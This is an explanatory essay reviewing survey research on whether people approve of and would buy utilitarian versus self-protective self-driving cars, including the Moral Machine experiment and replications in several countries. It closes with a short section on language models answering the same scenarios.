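In both the even-odds problem and the veil-of-ignorance problem, a single program decides what happens to you, whether you turn out to be the passenger or a pedestrian. A law or an industry standard would also apply one program to every car, but buying a car only determines the program in your own. The 2017 commentary correctly attributes the pedestrian's danger to "other cars employing the same algorithm". That danger is a good reason to want other people's cars to be utilitarian, but not to buy a utilitarian car yourself.

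Martin and colleagues asked about money, but they probably measured something closer to support for a common rule. This matters because the 2015 respondents were, on average, unwilling to have the law require the sacrifice. The veil-of-ignorance experiments measured views on policy directly, and they also suggest that support for a common utilitarian rule grows when people think about it impartially. These findings are compatible with a social dilemma, because the same people may still want a self-protective car when they are choosing only their own.

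Martin and colleagues can reasonably reply that asking people to imagine being only the passenger isn't neutral, because it draws attention to the small risk of owning a utilitarian car and leaves out the benefit of living among such cars. Buyers don't work out payoff tables, and many may never have thought about the pedestrian's side. On this view, a manufacturer could sell utilitarian cars without any law by describing both roles in its advertising, as Martin and colleagues recommend. The buyers it persuaded would be giving up a tiny amount of safety because the arrangement seemed fair to them, and people often make sacrifices like that.

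The reply rebuts the claim that the 2015 answers reveal a settled preference for self-protective cars. Adding a few words about being on the road raised the amount allocated to the utilitarian car by £20,000 out of a £50,000 budget, which would be unlikely if people's preferences were settled. But this doesn't show that people would still favour the utilitarian car if they understood what their purchase would change. An experiment could test that by describing both roles and explaining that each car follows the program its owner picked, so the participant's car can endanger the participant only as a passenger. If people still gave £40,000 to the utilitarian car, the reply would be much stronger. None of the three experiments included such a condition.

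### Choosing the outcome as a passenger or as a pedestrian

Other researchers assigned people to a role and asked only what the car should do, with no mention of buying it. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online studies in the United States and a seventh in a Danish laboratory. They showed participants two pictures, one of the car killing whoever is in it and one of it killing whoever is on the road, and asked them to pick one. In the first four studies, some participants had five seconds to answer and others had 30.

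The table shows the percentage of people who chose the outcome in which they would die. In the rows with two passengers, people who chose this outcome as a passenger also chose their companion's death.

| People at risk | As passenger, quick | As passenger, slow | As pedestrian, quick | As pedestrian, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 passenger, 1 pedestrian (Study 1) | 77 | 58 | 18 | 29 |
| The same, with the car heading for the barrier (Study 2) | 78 | 59 | 17 | 24 |
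| 2 passengers, 1 pedestrian (Study 3) | 71 | 50 | 4 | 60 |
| 2 passengers, one of them a child, 1 pedestrian (Study 4) | 66 | 50 | 12 | 57 |

In Studies 1 and 2, most people who imagined being the passenger chose to die so that a single pedestrian could live. Almost none would have done so if they had chosen purely to save themselves. The role they imagined did shift their answers somewhat towards self-protection. With time to think in Study 1, 42% of people in the passenger role chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 29% in the pedestrian role.

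Among slower answers from the pedestrian role, adding a second passenger raised the share willing to die for the passengers from about a quarter in Study 2 to 60% in Study 3. That was higher than in the passenger role, where only half chose to kill the pedestrian to save themselves and their companion. The groups in Study 3 averaged fewer than 50 people, so the exact figures are imprecise, and the drop to 4% among quick answers from the pedestrian role looks too extreme to rely on.

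The willingness to die for one other person is surprising because few people in the 2015 surveys approved of a one-for-one sacrifice. They may have disliked the idea of a car swerving out of its lane. Study 2 tested that explanation with a car that was already heading for the barrier and would have to change course to hit the pedestrian. The new setup made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the explanation, at least when people choose between pictures.

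A more likely reason is that the pedestrian in the pictures was on a marked crossing, where drivers are supposed to stop. In the Danish study, participants' odds of choosing to kill the pedestrian were 3.6 times as high when the pedestrian was crossing against a red light. Switching between the passenger and pedestrian roles had a smaller effect, multiplying the odds by 2.9.

Where the passenger sat also mattered. In Study 5, 82% of people in the passenger role chose their own death when the picture showed the passenger in the front, but only 55% did when the passenger was in the back. Nobody was driving in either picture. Frank and colleagues suggest that people hold a passenger in the usual driver's seat more responsible for what the car does. If so, self-sacrifice in these studies may partly reflect a habit of blaming drivers, and it could fade as people get used to driverless cars.

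In the Danish study, 128 people made choices first as observers and then as both passengers and pedestrians, with one to four people on each side. When they had up to a minute to answer, they chose to kill the pedestrians 58% of the time as passengers and 43% as pedestrians. In the six online studies combined, however, the difference between roles came mainly from quick answers and was not significant among people who took longer. People usually take time to choose a car, so the slower answers are the better guide to what a buyer might think.

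Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, varied the number of pedestrians more widely in experiments in Germany. In their first two experiments, with 325 and 365 people, participants chose between saving one passenger and saving one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Participants in the passenger role were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those in the pedestrian role were the most willing. Even in the passenger role, a majority chose to sacrifice themselves to save two or more pedestrians. The written results give majorities for each role, not exact percentages.

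Two further experiments, with 312 and 388 people, posed a choice between saving one pedestrian and saving one to ten passengers. More people in the pedestrian role now accepted their own death as the number of passengers grew, but they were still less willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people in the other roles were. Uninvolved observers tended to favor saving the larger group.

These results make it hard to read the 2015 purchase answers as support for the principle that a car should protect its owner, because somebody who held that principle would still hold it when imagining being the pedestrian. People seem to moderately favour themselves, whether they are in the car or on the crossing, but to care more about the number of lives saved. Favouring themselves is enough to make buyers prefer a car that protects them. But the same buyers may object to other people having such cars, so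 it would be misleading to say that they want machines in general to serve their owners.

People might find it easy to be generous when they see a crash drawn from above, because the danger doesn't feel real. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to show participants the coming crash from the viewpoint of a passenger or a pedestrian. According to the summary by Mayer and colleagues, people in the pedestrian role preferred the car to sacrifice its passenger, but people in both roles agreed that it should save the larger number. In the first of the virtual-reality studies, people in the two roles disagreed only when serious harm to the passenger looked likely, and those in the passenger role were then less willing to send the car off a cliff.

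*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) directly compared virtual reality with written descriptions and found that the method had little influence on people's decisions. So the willingness to sacrifice oneself probably doesn't come from the drawings, although participants in virtual reality also know they won't be hurt.

### Whether people hid selfish answers

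Participants might have chosen their own death because it sounded better than letting several strangers die. Mayer and colleagues tested this in a fifth experiment with 1,380 people, who imagined being a lone pedestrian in the path of a car with five passengers. One group answered directly whether the car should sacrifice its passengers to save the pedestrian. Of these, 41.0% said yes, so 59% preferred to die themselves.

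The other participants answered in a way that kept their opinion private. They considered the statement about the five passengers together with a harmless one, "I was born in November or December", and said either that they agreed with both or neither, or that they agreed with exactly one. The researchers don't know anyone's birthday, so they can't tell from a single answer what that person thinks about the car. But they know from official statistics that about 15.8% of Germans are born in those two months, so they can work out what percentage of the whole group agreed with the statement about the passengers.

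If π is the share who would sacrifice the five passengers, the share answering "both or neither" should be 0.158π + 0.842(1 − π). The first term covers people who agree with both statements, and the second covers people who agree with neither. If 57% give that answer, π is about 0.40. As a check, half of the participants in the private condition instead saw a statement about being born between January and October. The two halves produced compatible estimates, so there was no sign that people had misunderstood the instructions or answered carelessly.

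The private method gave an estimate of 40.1%, almost the same as the 41.0% who said yes openly. If people had been hiding selfish views, the private figure should have been higher. The method can detect answers distorted by embarrassment. In an earlier study during the pandemic, 94.5% of people openly claimed to wash their hands properly, but the private estimate was only 78.1%. It could still have missed a small bias here, because the margins of error allow for a difference of five or six percentage points.

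Privacy also doesn't correct honest mistakes. A person may sincerely but wrongly believe that they would accept death to save five strangers. Mayer and colleagues used the private method to ask what the car should do, from the point of view of somebody outside it, but not to ask which car people would buy. Selfish answers to that second question are easier to give openly, since shoppers don't usually feel that they have to apologise for wanting a safe car.

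## Whether the gap appears in other countries and with other measures

The purchase ratings in the 2015 surveys came from a few hundred fairly young Americans moving sliders on a screen. Later researchers surveyed people in other countries and used other measures. They mostly found the same gap between approval and purchase, but they disagree on whether people would rather have the self-protective car.

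Morita and Managi, in *Causes of Social Dilemma* (2019), came closest to a direct replication, in which new people answer a study's original questions on the same scales. They translated questions from Study 3 of the 2015 surveys into Japanese. In their scenario, a self-driving car is on a bridge when ten pedestrians appear, and it can either hit them or swerve into the river and kill everyone aboard. Respondents used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate what was moral and how likely they were to buy each car. Their analysis, unlike that of the American surveys, covered only people who had at least some intention of buying a self-driving car.

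A conceptual replication tests the same claim with different questions. Liu and Liu (2021), in *Selfish or Utilitarian Automated Vehicles*, asked people how morally right each car was, whether they intended to use it and how much extra they would pay for it. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked people which cars they would design and which they would buy. Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, asked some people how self-driving cars in general should be programmed and others how their own should be. *Understanding Passenger Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) covers the related question of how much passengers would like, trust and use each car.

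The years in the table are years of publication.

| Study | Respondents | Kind | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morita and Managi, 2019 | 14,829 people in Japan | close to direct | sliders, 0 to 100 | sacrifice moral: 59; would buy utilitarian: 39; would buy self-protective: 42 |
| Gill, 2021 | 1,006 people in the US | conceptual | choice of three programs | more people chose to protect passengers when the car was their own |
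| Liu and Liu, 2021 | 580 people (team based in China) | conceptual | moral rating, intention to use, extra payment | moral ratings about equal; self-protective car ahead on use and payment |
| Sui, 2023 | 460 people in China | conceptual | yes or no to designing and to buying | utilitarian: 56% design, 44% buy; self-protective: 39% design, 42% buy |
| *Understanding Passenger Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2023 | participants in two studies | neighbouring | liking, use, trust | self-protective car ahead against one pedestrian; mostly no preference against several |

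It is unclear whether anyone has run a preregistered direct replication, in which researchers publish their questions and analysis plan before collecting answers, or whether work from 2025 and 2026 agrees with these results. The Japanese survey appears in several publications, including the doctoral thesis *Consumers' Evaluation of Japan's Resource Policies* (Morita, 2020), which dates the main round of questions to March 2017. These publications add detail but don't count as separate confirmations.

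### Approving of a car and buying it

In Japan, the average rating for the morality of the sacrifice was 20 points higher than the average interest in buying the utilitarian car. The gap is real, but its size is hard to interpret because the two sliders measure different things.

Sui's questions are easier to compare because both were yes-or-no and about the same car. In the story, a car carrying its owner has lost its brakes and is heading for five pedestrians. It can swerve, which will kill either the owner or one other pedestrian. As designers, 55.7% of participants said they would build a car that sacrifices the one to save the five, but only 44.1% said they would buy it. For the self-protective car, which Sui calls egoist, the figures were 39.1% for building and 41.5% for buying.

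Sui tested whether the people who would design a car were also the people who would buy it, and found that they mostly were. That test doesn't show whether the 12-point drop for the utilitarian car could be due to chance, but we can work this out from the published figures. About 75 people would design the utilitarian car but not buy it, and about 22 would buy it but not design it. If people were equally likely to switch in either direction, a split this uneven would almost never occur. For the self-protective car, the split was about 24 to 35, which could easily be chance. So people were less willing to buy the utilitarian car than to design it, but they weren't clearly more willing to buy the self-protective car than to design it.

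Liu and Liu's participants saw more benefit in a self-protective car than in a utilitarian one, were more inclined to use it and would pay a higher premium for it. They judged the two cars about equally right, so their moral views conflicted little with their preference for the self-protective car. They weren't keen to adopt either car, and Liu and Liu suggest that this general reluctance is a more pressing problem than rare crash dilemmas.

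Liu (2021) concluded in *Public Responses to Selfish and Utilitarian Self-Driving Vehicles*, a conference summary of the research, that the self-protective car seems "more socially acceptable". I think "more acceptable to its users" would be more accurate, because the measures were about using and paying for the car, and pedestrians also have to accept the cars that other people use.

### Which car people would rather have

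Morita and Managi reported something missing from the *Science* paper, namely how many individuals rated each car higher as a purchase:

- 36.7% were more likely to buy the self-protective car.
- 32.3% were more likely to buy the utilitarian car.
- 13.7% gave both cars the same rating above zero.
- 17.3% gave both cars zero.

The self-protective car was the most common preference, but far fewer than half of respondents chose it. Even among those who rated one car above the other, only 53% favoured it.

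Morita and Managi also compared these preferences with people's moral views. Among those who leaned towards the sacrifice as the moral choice and preferred one car to the other, 3,952 (61%) were more likely to buy the utilitarian car and 2,489 (39%) the self-protective one. Some reporting on the American surveys had claimed that most people who approved of the sacrifice wanted a self-protective car for themselves, but this was false in Japan. Among people who thought the car should stay on course, 78% of those with a preference favoured the self-protective car. Most people in both groups wanted the car that matched their moral view, but those who approved of the sacrifice were about twice as likely to want the car that didn't.

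Sui's participants showed no clear preference between the utilitarian and self-protective cars, but most preferred a third car, the hybrid. It protects its owner whenever the owner is in danger, and saves the larger number when only pedestrians are at risk. Most participants (77.4%) said they would buy the hybrid, and 68.9% chose it as the car they would most like to buy.

The hybrid never sacrifices its owner, although Sui describes it as a balance between self-sacrifice and reducing harm. When the choice is between the owner and five pedestrians, it does the same thing as the self-protective car, yet the share of people willing to buy it was 36 percentage points higher. Perhaps people didn't mind that the self-protective car put its owner first, but objected that it seemed to disregard everyone else's safety. If so, they want a car that protects them even when that harms others, but that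 also protects others when it can do so without harming them.

That would be important evidence that people favour machines that serve their owners, but the procedure has a flaw. Every participant saw the cars in the same order, with the hybrid last. After rejecting two cars for opposite reasons, people may have welcomed anything described as a combination of both, without noticing that the hybrid always put its owner first. Varying the order and stating who dies in each case would show how much of the hybrid's popularity remains.

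The Japanese figures on willingness to pay don't help settle which car people prefer. Morita's thesis estimates that the average potential buyer would pay 442,000 yen, then about $3,900, to add full automation to a petrol car. The estimate comes from choices between cards that varied the level of automation, the type of engine and the price, and none of the cards mentioned what the car would do in a crash dilemma. In later questions, people willing to pay more leaned only slightly further towards the self-protective car. An extra 100,000 yen was associated with a shift of about 0.4 points in that direction on a scale from −100 to 100.

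### Why the results differ

Study 3's median purchase ratings for the two cars were 31 points apart, while the Japanese averages differ by only 3. The larger American gap may not be due to culture, because the American figures come from people who imagined riding with a family member, while the Japanese averages include people who imagined riding alone or with a coworker.

The thesis gives enough detail to separate these groups roughly. By my calculation, Japanese respondents riding alone favoured the utilitarian car by about 2 points, and those with a family member aboard favoured the self-protective car by about 7. (The 2019 article attributes the larger effect to coworkers, but its labels seem to be swapped, since its predictions for families agree with the thesis.) This fits the reading of the American chart that has lone riders slightly preferring the utilitarian car. In *Understanding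 Passenger Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles*, by contrast, varying the passenger did not affect how well people accepted the cars.

Age may explain more of the difference between the countries. The Americans had a median age of about 30, and the Japanese averaged 48. Morita and Managi's model predicts that a 20-year-old with a family member aboard will favour the self-protective car by 21 points, and a 69-year-old by only 1. It would put a 30-year-old at about 17 points, much closer to the American result. Comparing a difference between averages with a difference between medians is crude, but age could account for a good part of the apparent national difference.

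The number of lives at stake also matters. In *Understanding Passenger Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles*, people imagining themselves as the passenger preferred a self-protective car to one that would protect others or decide at random when protecting the passenger would kill one pedestrian. When several pedestrians were at risk, they mostly had no preference. The preference for self-protection was clearest in the one-for-one case, where there may be hardly any gap between what people approve of and what they would buy, since few of the 2015 respondents approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

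Some of the variation comes from the way people had to answer. A man who is barely interested in self-driving cars might give the utilitarian car 10 out of 100 and the self-protective car 20. On separate scales, his ratings differ by only 10 points. If he had to divide £50,000 in the same proportion, as in the budget experiments of Martin and colleagues, he would give about £33,000 to the self-protective car and £17,000 to the other, and would look like a keen supporter of self-protection. The 17.3% of Japanese respondents who gave both cars zero would have had to spend the money on something they didn't want.

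Answers can also depend on whether people compare two situations or see only one. In Study 6 of the American surveys, the same people considered buying with and without a law requiring the sacrifice, and they were much less interested with it. Morita told about half of the Japanese respondents that such a law existed and the rest that it didn't, and purchase interest hardly differed between the two groups. Morita suggests that Japanese respondents were less willing to make the decision themselves. But someone who reads only about the law has nothing to compare it with, and may not think about the freedom they have lost. Researchers would have to use the same procedure in both countries to show that the Japanese mind regulation less.

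### Attempts to close the gap

In 2017 Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan suggested two ways to overcome the social dilemma. Manufacturers and governments could stress how much safer self-driving cars would make everyone, including passengers, or appeal to buyers' wish to be seen as virtuous.

The Japanese data count against stressing overall safety. Morita and Managi asked how the number of accidents would change if every car drove itself. People who expected fewer accidents gave the sacrifice higher moral ratings, but they also had a stronger preference for buying the self-protective car. Its predicted lead over the utilitarian car was under half a point among people who expected many more accidents and about 14 points among those who expected many fewer. Greater trust was associated with more interest in the self-protective car but had almost no association with interest in the utilitarian one.

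Morita and Managi offer two explanations. People who trust the technology may believe that the utilitarian car really would kill them when its program called for it. Or they may feel free to buy a self-protective car because they expect crash dilemmas to be rare. Either explanation makes it less likely that people avoid utilitarian cars mainly because they distrust the software, since trust should then make those cars more attractive. But the evidence is a correlation, and the model explains only about 7% of the variation in people's preferences. This evidence doesn't justify Morita and Managi's suggestion that the dilemma may last until there are no accidents.

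Gill tested the appeal to virtue directly, along with two other interventions. Participants could choose to protect passengers, to protect pedestrians or to have no priority, so this was not a forced choice between two outcomes. Each person answered one of six versions of the question:

1. How should self-driving cars be programmed in general?
2. How should a car you buy for yourself be programmed?
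3. How should a car you rent for yourself be programmed?
4. The same as the second, after reading that most people in earlier research had chosen to protect pedestrians or to have no priority.
5. The same as the second, with "no priority" as the factory setting, which the buyer could change.
6. The same as the second, with the buyer's choice visible to other people.

Significantly more people chose to protect passengers in each of the five versions about their own use than in the general one. Each person answered only one version, so the difference can't come from people comparing their answers about themselves with their answers about others. Renting made no detectable difference, so the preference doesn't seem to depend on owning the car. This is some evidence against the idea that people who would refuse to buy a utilitarian car might be happy to ride in one.

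None of the three interventions had a detectable effect, but the study was too small to conclude that they don't work. With about 168 people per version, it had only about an even chance of detecting a true change of 10 percentage points. Gill calls the evidence preliminary and notes that the choices had no real consequences, which is a particular problem for these interventions. A factory setting usually works because people don't bother to change it, but Gill's participants had to answer the question anyway. They also couldn't gain real admiration for their generosity from an imaginary audience.

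According to the caption to Gill's chart, the message about other people's choices described a majority for protecting *passengers* or having no priority, which would have pushed people the other way. This may be a mistake in the caption, but the result for that version is hard to use until someone checks the wording. All the participants had also just completed a long questionnaire about the problems facing self-driving cars, in which they rated the choice between passenger and pedestrian as the most important one to solve. They were probably thinking about their own safety more than most car buyers would be.

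Gill also separately analyzed the 24% of participants who were most interested in buying a self-driving car. These likely early adopters were younger and more often male than the rest, and a larger share of them wanted cars to protect passengers. Their answers were similar whether they were asked about cars in general or about their own, but only about 40 of them can have been asked about cars in general, too few to rule out a gap of 15 percentage points.

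If this finding holds up, these buyers would be content for everyone to have a self-protective car, so what they approve of would match what they want for themselves. Their cars would still be just as dangerous to pedestrians. Persuading people to approve of self-protective cars for everyone would therefore close the gap without making pedestrians any safer.

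## What the Moral Machine measured

In June 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff, Rahwan and several colleagues followed the trio's 2015 surveys with a much larger experiment, a website called the Moral Machine. It showed visitors a series of crash dilemmas and asked, "What should the self-driving car do?" *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions, none of them about buying a car, that about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories had made by December 2017.

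Participants chose to visit the site rather than being recruited by the researchers. According to Scientific American, news of it spread mostly by word of mouth and through popular YouTubers such as PewDiePie. Visitors could see how their choices compared with everyone else's, which gave them a reason to play and to tell their friends.

### How the site generated a crash

A visitor saw two pictures side by side, one of the car staying on course and one of it swerving, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. The 20 possible characters included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In one example, the brakes have failed and three elderly people are crossing against the signal. Staying on course kills them, and swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

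Each session presented 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 were split evenly among gender, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of characters. In these 12, the software also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was in the car or both were on the road, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine attributes produced about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

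This design fixed a weakness of the 2015 stories, in which staying on course always saved the passenger. On the Moral Machine, the car was sometimes heading for a barrier and had to swerve into pedestrians to save the people inside. This let the researchers separate a preference for saving passengers from a preference for staying on course.

### The average marginal component effect

Awad and colleagues summarised the answers with a statistic called the average marginal component effect. It measures how much the chance that visitors spare a character changes when one attribute changes, averaged over all the other attributes. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the attribute made no difference on average.

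The effect for age was 0.49, meaning that visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. When a young group faced an old group, visitors had to spare one or the other, so the two chances add up to 100%. Visitors therefore spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%.

An invented example shows how one set of answers can yield several effects. Suppose visitors judge 200 crashes between passengers and pedestrians.

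| | Pedestrians spared | Passengers spared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 crashes with more pedestrians | 80 | 20 |
| 100 crashes with more passengers | 30 | 70 |

Pedestrians survive in 110 of the 200 crashes (55%) and passengers in 90 (45%), so the effect of being a pedestrian is 0.10. The larger group survives in 150 crashes (75%) and the smaller in 50 (25%), so the effect of being in the larger group is 0.50. Neither effect biases the estimate of the other, because pedestrians are the larger group in exactly half the crashes.

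The average doesn't show how opinions are distributed. An effect of 0.10 could mean that every visitor leaned slightly towards pedestrians, or that 55% of visitors always spared the pedestrians and 45% always spared the passengers. In the second case, nearly half of visitors would want cars to put their passengers first.

### Passengers against pedestrians

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare pedestrians over passengers, but of the nine preferences measured, only the one for staying on course was weaker. In the accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues wrote that both seemed "too weak to be fully relevant for policy debates", but the published version omits this remark.

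The preference for pedestrians was also the least reliable. The American visitors who filled in the site's demographic survey were younger and more often male than Americans in general. Awad and colleagues reweighted their answers to match the US population on gender, age, income and education. Every effect except the preference for pedestrians kept its direction and rank. The Moral Machine therefore doesn't reliably show whether Americans in general favour pedestrians over passengers, or the reverse.

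Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the 2015 surveys, where only 23% approved of sacrificing one passenger to save one pedestrian. On the Moral Machine, the preference for pedestrians was slightly stronger than the preference for staying on course. If the two effects add, a slight majority of visitors would have the car swerve and kill its passenger in the one-for-one case. Frank and colleagues, who also showed people pictures of the two outcomes, found a similar willingness to let the passenger die. People may find it easier to click on a picture than to say that sacrificing someone is moral, but the samples also differed.

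### Judging as an onlooker

The Moral Machine measured what people approve of in a self-driving car, which is only one side of the gap between approval and purchase. Visitors judged the scenarios as observers, not as passengers or pedestrians, and weren't told who owned the car. The site didn't ask whether they would buy the car, ride in it or pay more for it.

Suppose two visitors to the Moral Machine both click to save five pedestrians and let one passenger die. One would buy a car that did this, while the other would want such cars on the road but buy a car that would protect her instead. Their clicks are identical, so however many people play, the Moral Machine's data can't show whether a population has a large gap between approving of such cars and being willing to buy one, or no gap at all.

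The experiment does give strong evidence about what people approve of, since its visitors clearly favoured saving more lives. But that result is an average over crashes in which the smaller group was in the car and crashes in which everyone at risk was on foot, so it measures support for saving the larger number in general. Since visitors gave so little weight to whether people were in the car or on foot, most of that support probably extends to sacrificing passengers.

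The site also never told visitors that a character was their spouse or child. Awad and colleagues justified this by citing their earlier finding of no strong effect of such relationships on moral preferences. That may be reason enough in a study of moral preferences, but the clearest preference for buying the self-protective car in 2015 came from people who imagined a relative in the car with them.

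They also wrote that people's willingness to buy self-driving cars would depend on how acceptable they found the cars' ethical rules. But the 2015 surveys suggest that people can approve of a rule and still not want to buy a car that follows it. If a government adopted the rule people chose in the Moral Machine, those same people might not buy the cars.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents from the Southern cluster also cared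 less about sparing humans over pets and more about sparing women.

The preference for saving more lives was stronger in individualistic countries. Visitors from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. However, the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers was about the same in all three clusters, so the experiment gives no evidence that onlookers in some parts of the world think a car should put its passengers first. It does suggest that approval of the utilitarian car varies. A country could therefore have a small gap between approval of the car and willingness to buy it because its people approve of it less, even if they are no more willing to buy it.

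In 2020, the same group published a follow-up (listed on the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page) that analysed how 70,000 people in 42 countries answered three classic trolley dilemmas. It found that some patterns were universal and others varied between countries. The results help show how widely people accept sacrificing one person to save several. But the dilemmas don't involve cars or buying them, so the follow-up can't test the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy either.

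### Self-selected visitors

Only 27% of the visitors who gave their details were women, and most visitors were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. People who choose to play an online game about who should die may also differ from other people in ways that demographic questions don't measure.

Awad and colleagues acknowledged that policymakers shouldn't treat the data as the final word on what societies want. They defended its reliability by noting that the differences between countries match known cultural groupings and economic conditions. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its visitors' choices tended to differ from American ones. These patterns are good evidence that the clicks weren't random, but they don't show that the averages are right. If visitors everywhere favored saving pedestrians ten points more than their compatriots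 did, the differences between countries would be the same.

They also argued that their visitors resembled the people most likely to adopt self-driving cars early. If so, the site reached likely buyers but did not measure what they would buy. The resemblance may be limited, though, because an unusually large share of Gill's likely early adopters wanted cars to protect passengers.

### No option to treat people equally

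Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose between two outcomes, so someone who thought that a car should ignore gender still had to let either the man or the woman die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in Britain. About half chose between two policies, such as killing men to save women or the reverse, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those without that option, 87.7% chose to save women over men, while 97.9% of those with it chose equal treatment.

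Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had made equality too attractive, because the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. One could just as accurately describe the third as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, as the reply pointed out, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore social status. The wording may not explain the whole fall, since the second study also drew its participants from a different source.

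The reply also included unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After a session, visitors could set nine sliders to show how much each attribute should count, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. The table compares the most common answers from the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider with the most common answers in Bigman and Gray's first study. It orders the attributes by the size of their effect in the original experiment, largest first.

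| Attribute | Spared more often in the forced choices | Most common answer in Bigman and Gray | Most common slider answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | humans | not asked | save humans |
| Number | the larger group | save more | save more |
| Age | the young | treat equally | save the young |
| Lawfulness | people crossing legally | treat equally | save people crossing legally |
| Social status | people of higher status | treat equally | treat equally |
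| Fitness | the fit | treat equally | treat equally |
| Gender | women | treat equally | treat equally |
| Passenger or pedestrian | pedestrians | treat equally | treat equally |
| Action | the group that staying on course spares | treat equally | treat equally |

The two sides still disagree about age and lawfulness, but not about passengers and pedestrians. With either method, the most common view was that a car should give neither passengers nor pedestrians priority, and most people wanted the larger group saved. A car that does both is utilitarian, so the approval side of the gap remains when people can choose equal treatment. The results also suggest that the slight preference for pedestrians arose partly because people had to pick someone.

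Bigman and Gray's participants also answered as onlookers. They said how cars in general should be programmed, and someone who wants all cars to treat everyone equally may still want an exception for their own. Awad and colleagues replied that "actual consumer choices cannot yet be recorded", which explains why they relied on stated preferences. But they could have asked people which cars they would buy, as some of these researchers had in 2015.

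### Leaving it to chance

Treating a passenger and a pedestrian equally doesn't settle whom the car should save when it can save only one of them. One answer is to choose at random. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, asked 935 people in Germany and the United States about this.

In the first study by Bodenschatz and colleagues, German students earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. Some then had to decide whether one other person or two other people should lose their earnings, or let a computer choose between these outcomes with equal odds. When the losses were real, 48% of the 50 deciders took the money from one person and 46% left it to chance. When the losses were hypothetical, 55.8% of the 52 deciders took the money from one person and 34.6% left it to chance. The researchers suggest that real consequences make chance more appealing,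 but with groups this small, the 11-point difference could easily be luck.

Another 72 students divided 100 points between the possible decisions according to how moral they thought each one was. Half gave the most points to leaving the decision to chance, which suggests that people who left it to chance weren't simply avoiding a hard choice. In the American study about cars, 389 people read that an empty self-driving car must kill either one bystander or two. Of these, 67.6% wanted it to kill one, and 30.6% wanted it to choose at random.

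A two-option survey misses that minority. But the car was empty and the students making the decisions kept their own earnings, so none of them was choosing whether to put themselves at risk. Bodenschatz and colleagues suggest that people at risk might accept a random draw more readily than a certain sacrifice.

A random draw would make self-protective cars less tempting to buyers, but still tempting. Using the numbers in the earlier payoff table, if every car tossed a coin between its one passenger and ten pedestrians, each person's yearly risk would be 5.5 in 10 million, with 0.5 from their own car and 5 from other people's. An owner who switched to a self-protective car would lower their risk by 0.5, half as much as if they had switched from a utilitarian car. Everyone would be safer than if all cars were self-protective, where the risk is 10, but much less safe than if all were utilitarian,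 where it is 1.

### What a majority can settle

Even a perfect survey would show only what people think, and a majority can be wrong. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that forces visitors to choose between saving black and white characters. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but they would not show that people want racist cars or that anyone should build them.

Awad and colleagues largely accept this. They write that public preferences needn't be the main guide to policy, and that officials should know about them mainly so they can explain their decisions and prepare for a backlash. Their example is the German ethical rules from 2017, which prohibit cars from distinguishing between people by age, although visitors strongly preferred to spare children. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, they added that visitors' choices had shown a bias against low-status characters,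 but that visitors would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

This objection counts against using the Moral Machine to decide how cars ought to behave. It matters less for predicting what people will buy, since buyers may act on morally indefensible preferences.

### Language models as respondents

Researchers now put the same scenarios to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They usually compute the nine effects from a model's answers and measure how much they differ from the human effects, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026). Bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models in 2025 and found that larger ones came closer to the human averages, according to *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026).

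A model's answers can depend heavily on its instructions. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, told three models to answer as particular kinds of people. OpenAI's GPT-4o reversed its preference for sparing high-status characters when told it was a progressive person. No human group in the comparison, including progressives, showed such a reversal. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, asked models to predict how groups of people had answered, and found that the models did worse on the Moral Machine than on ordinary opinion surveys.

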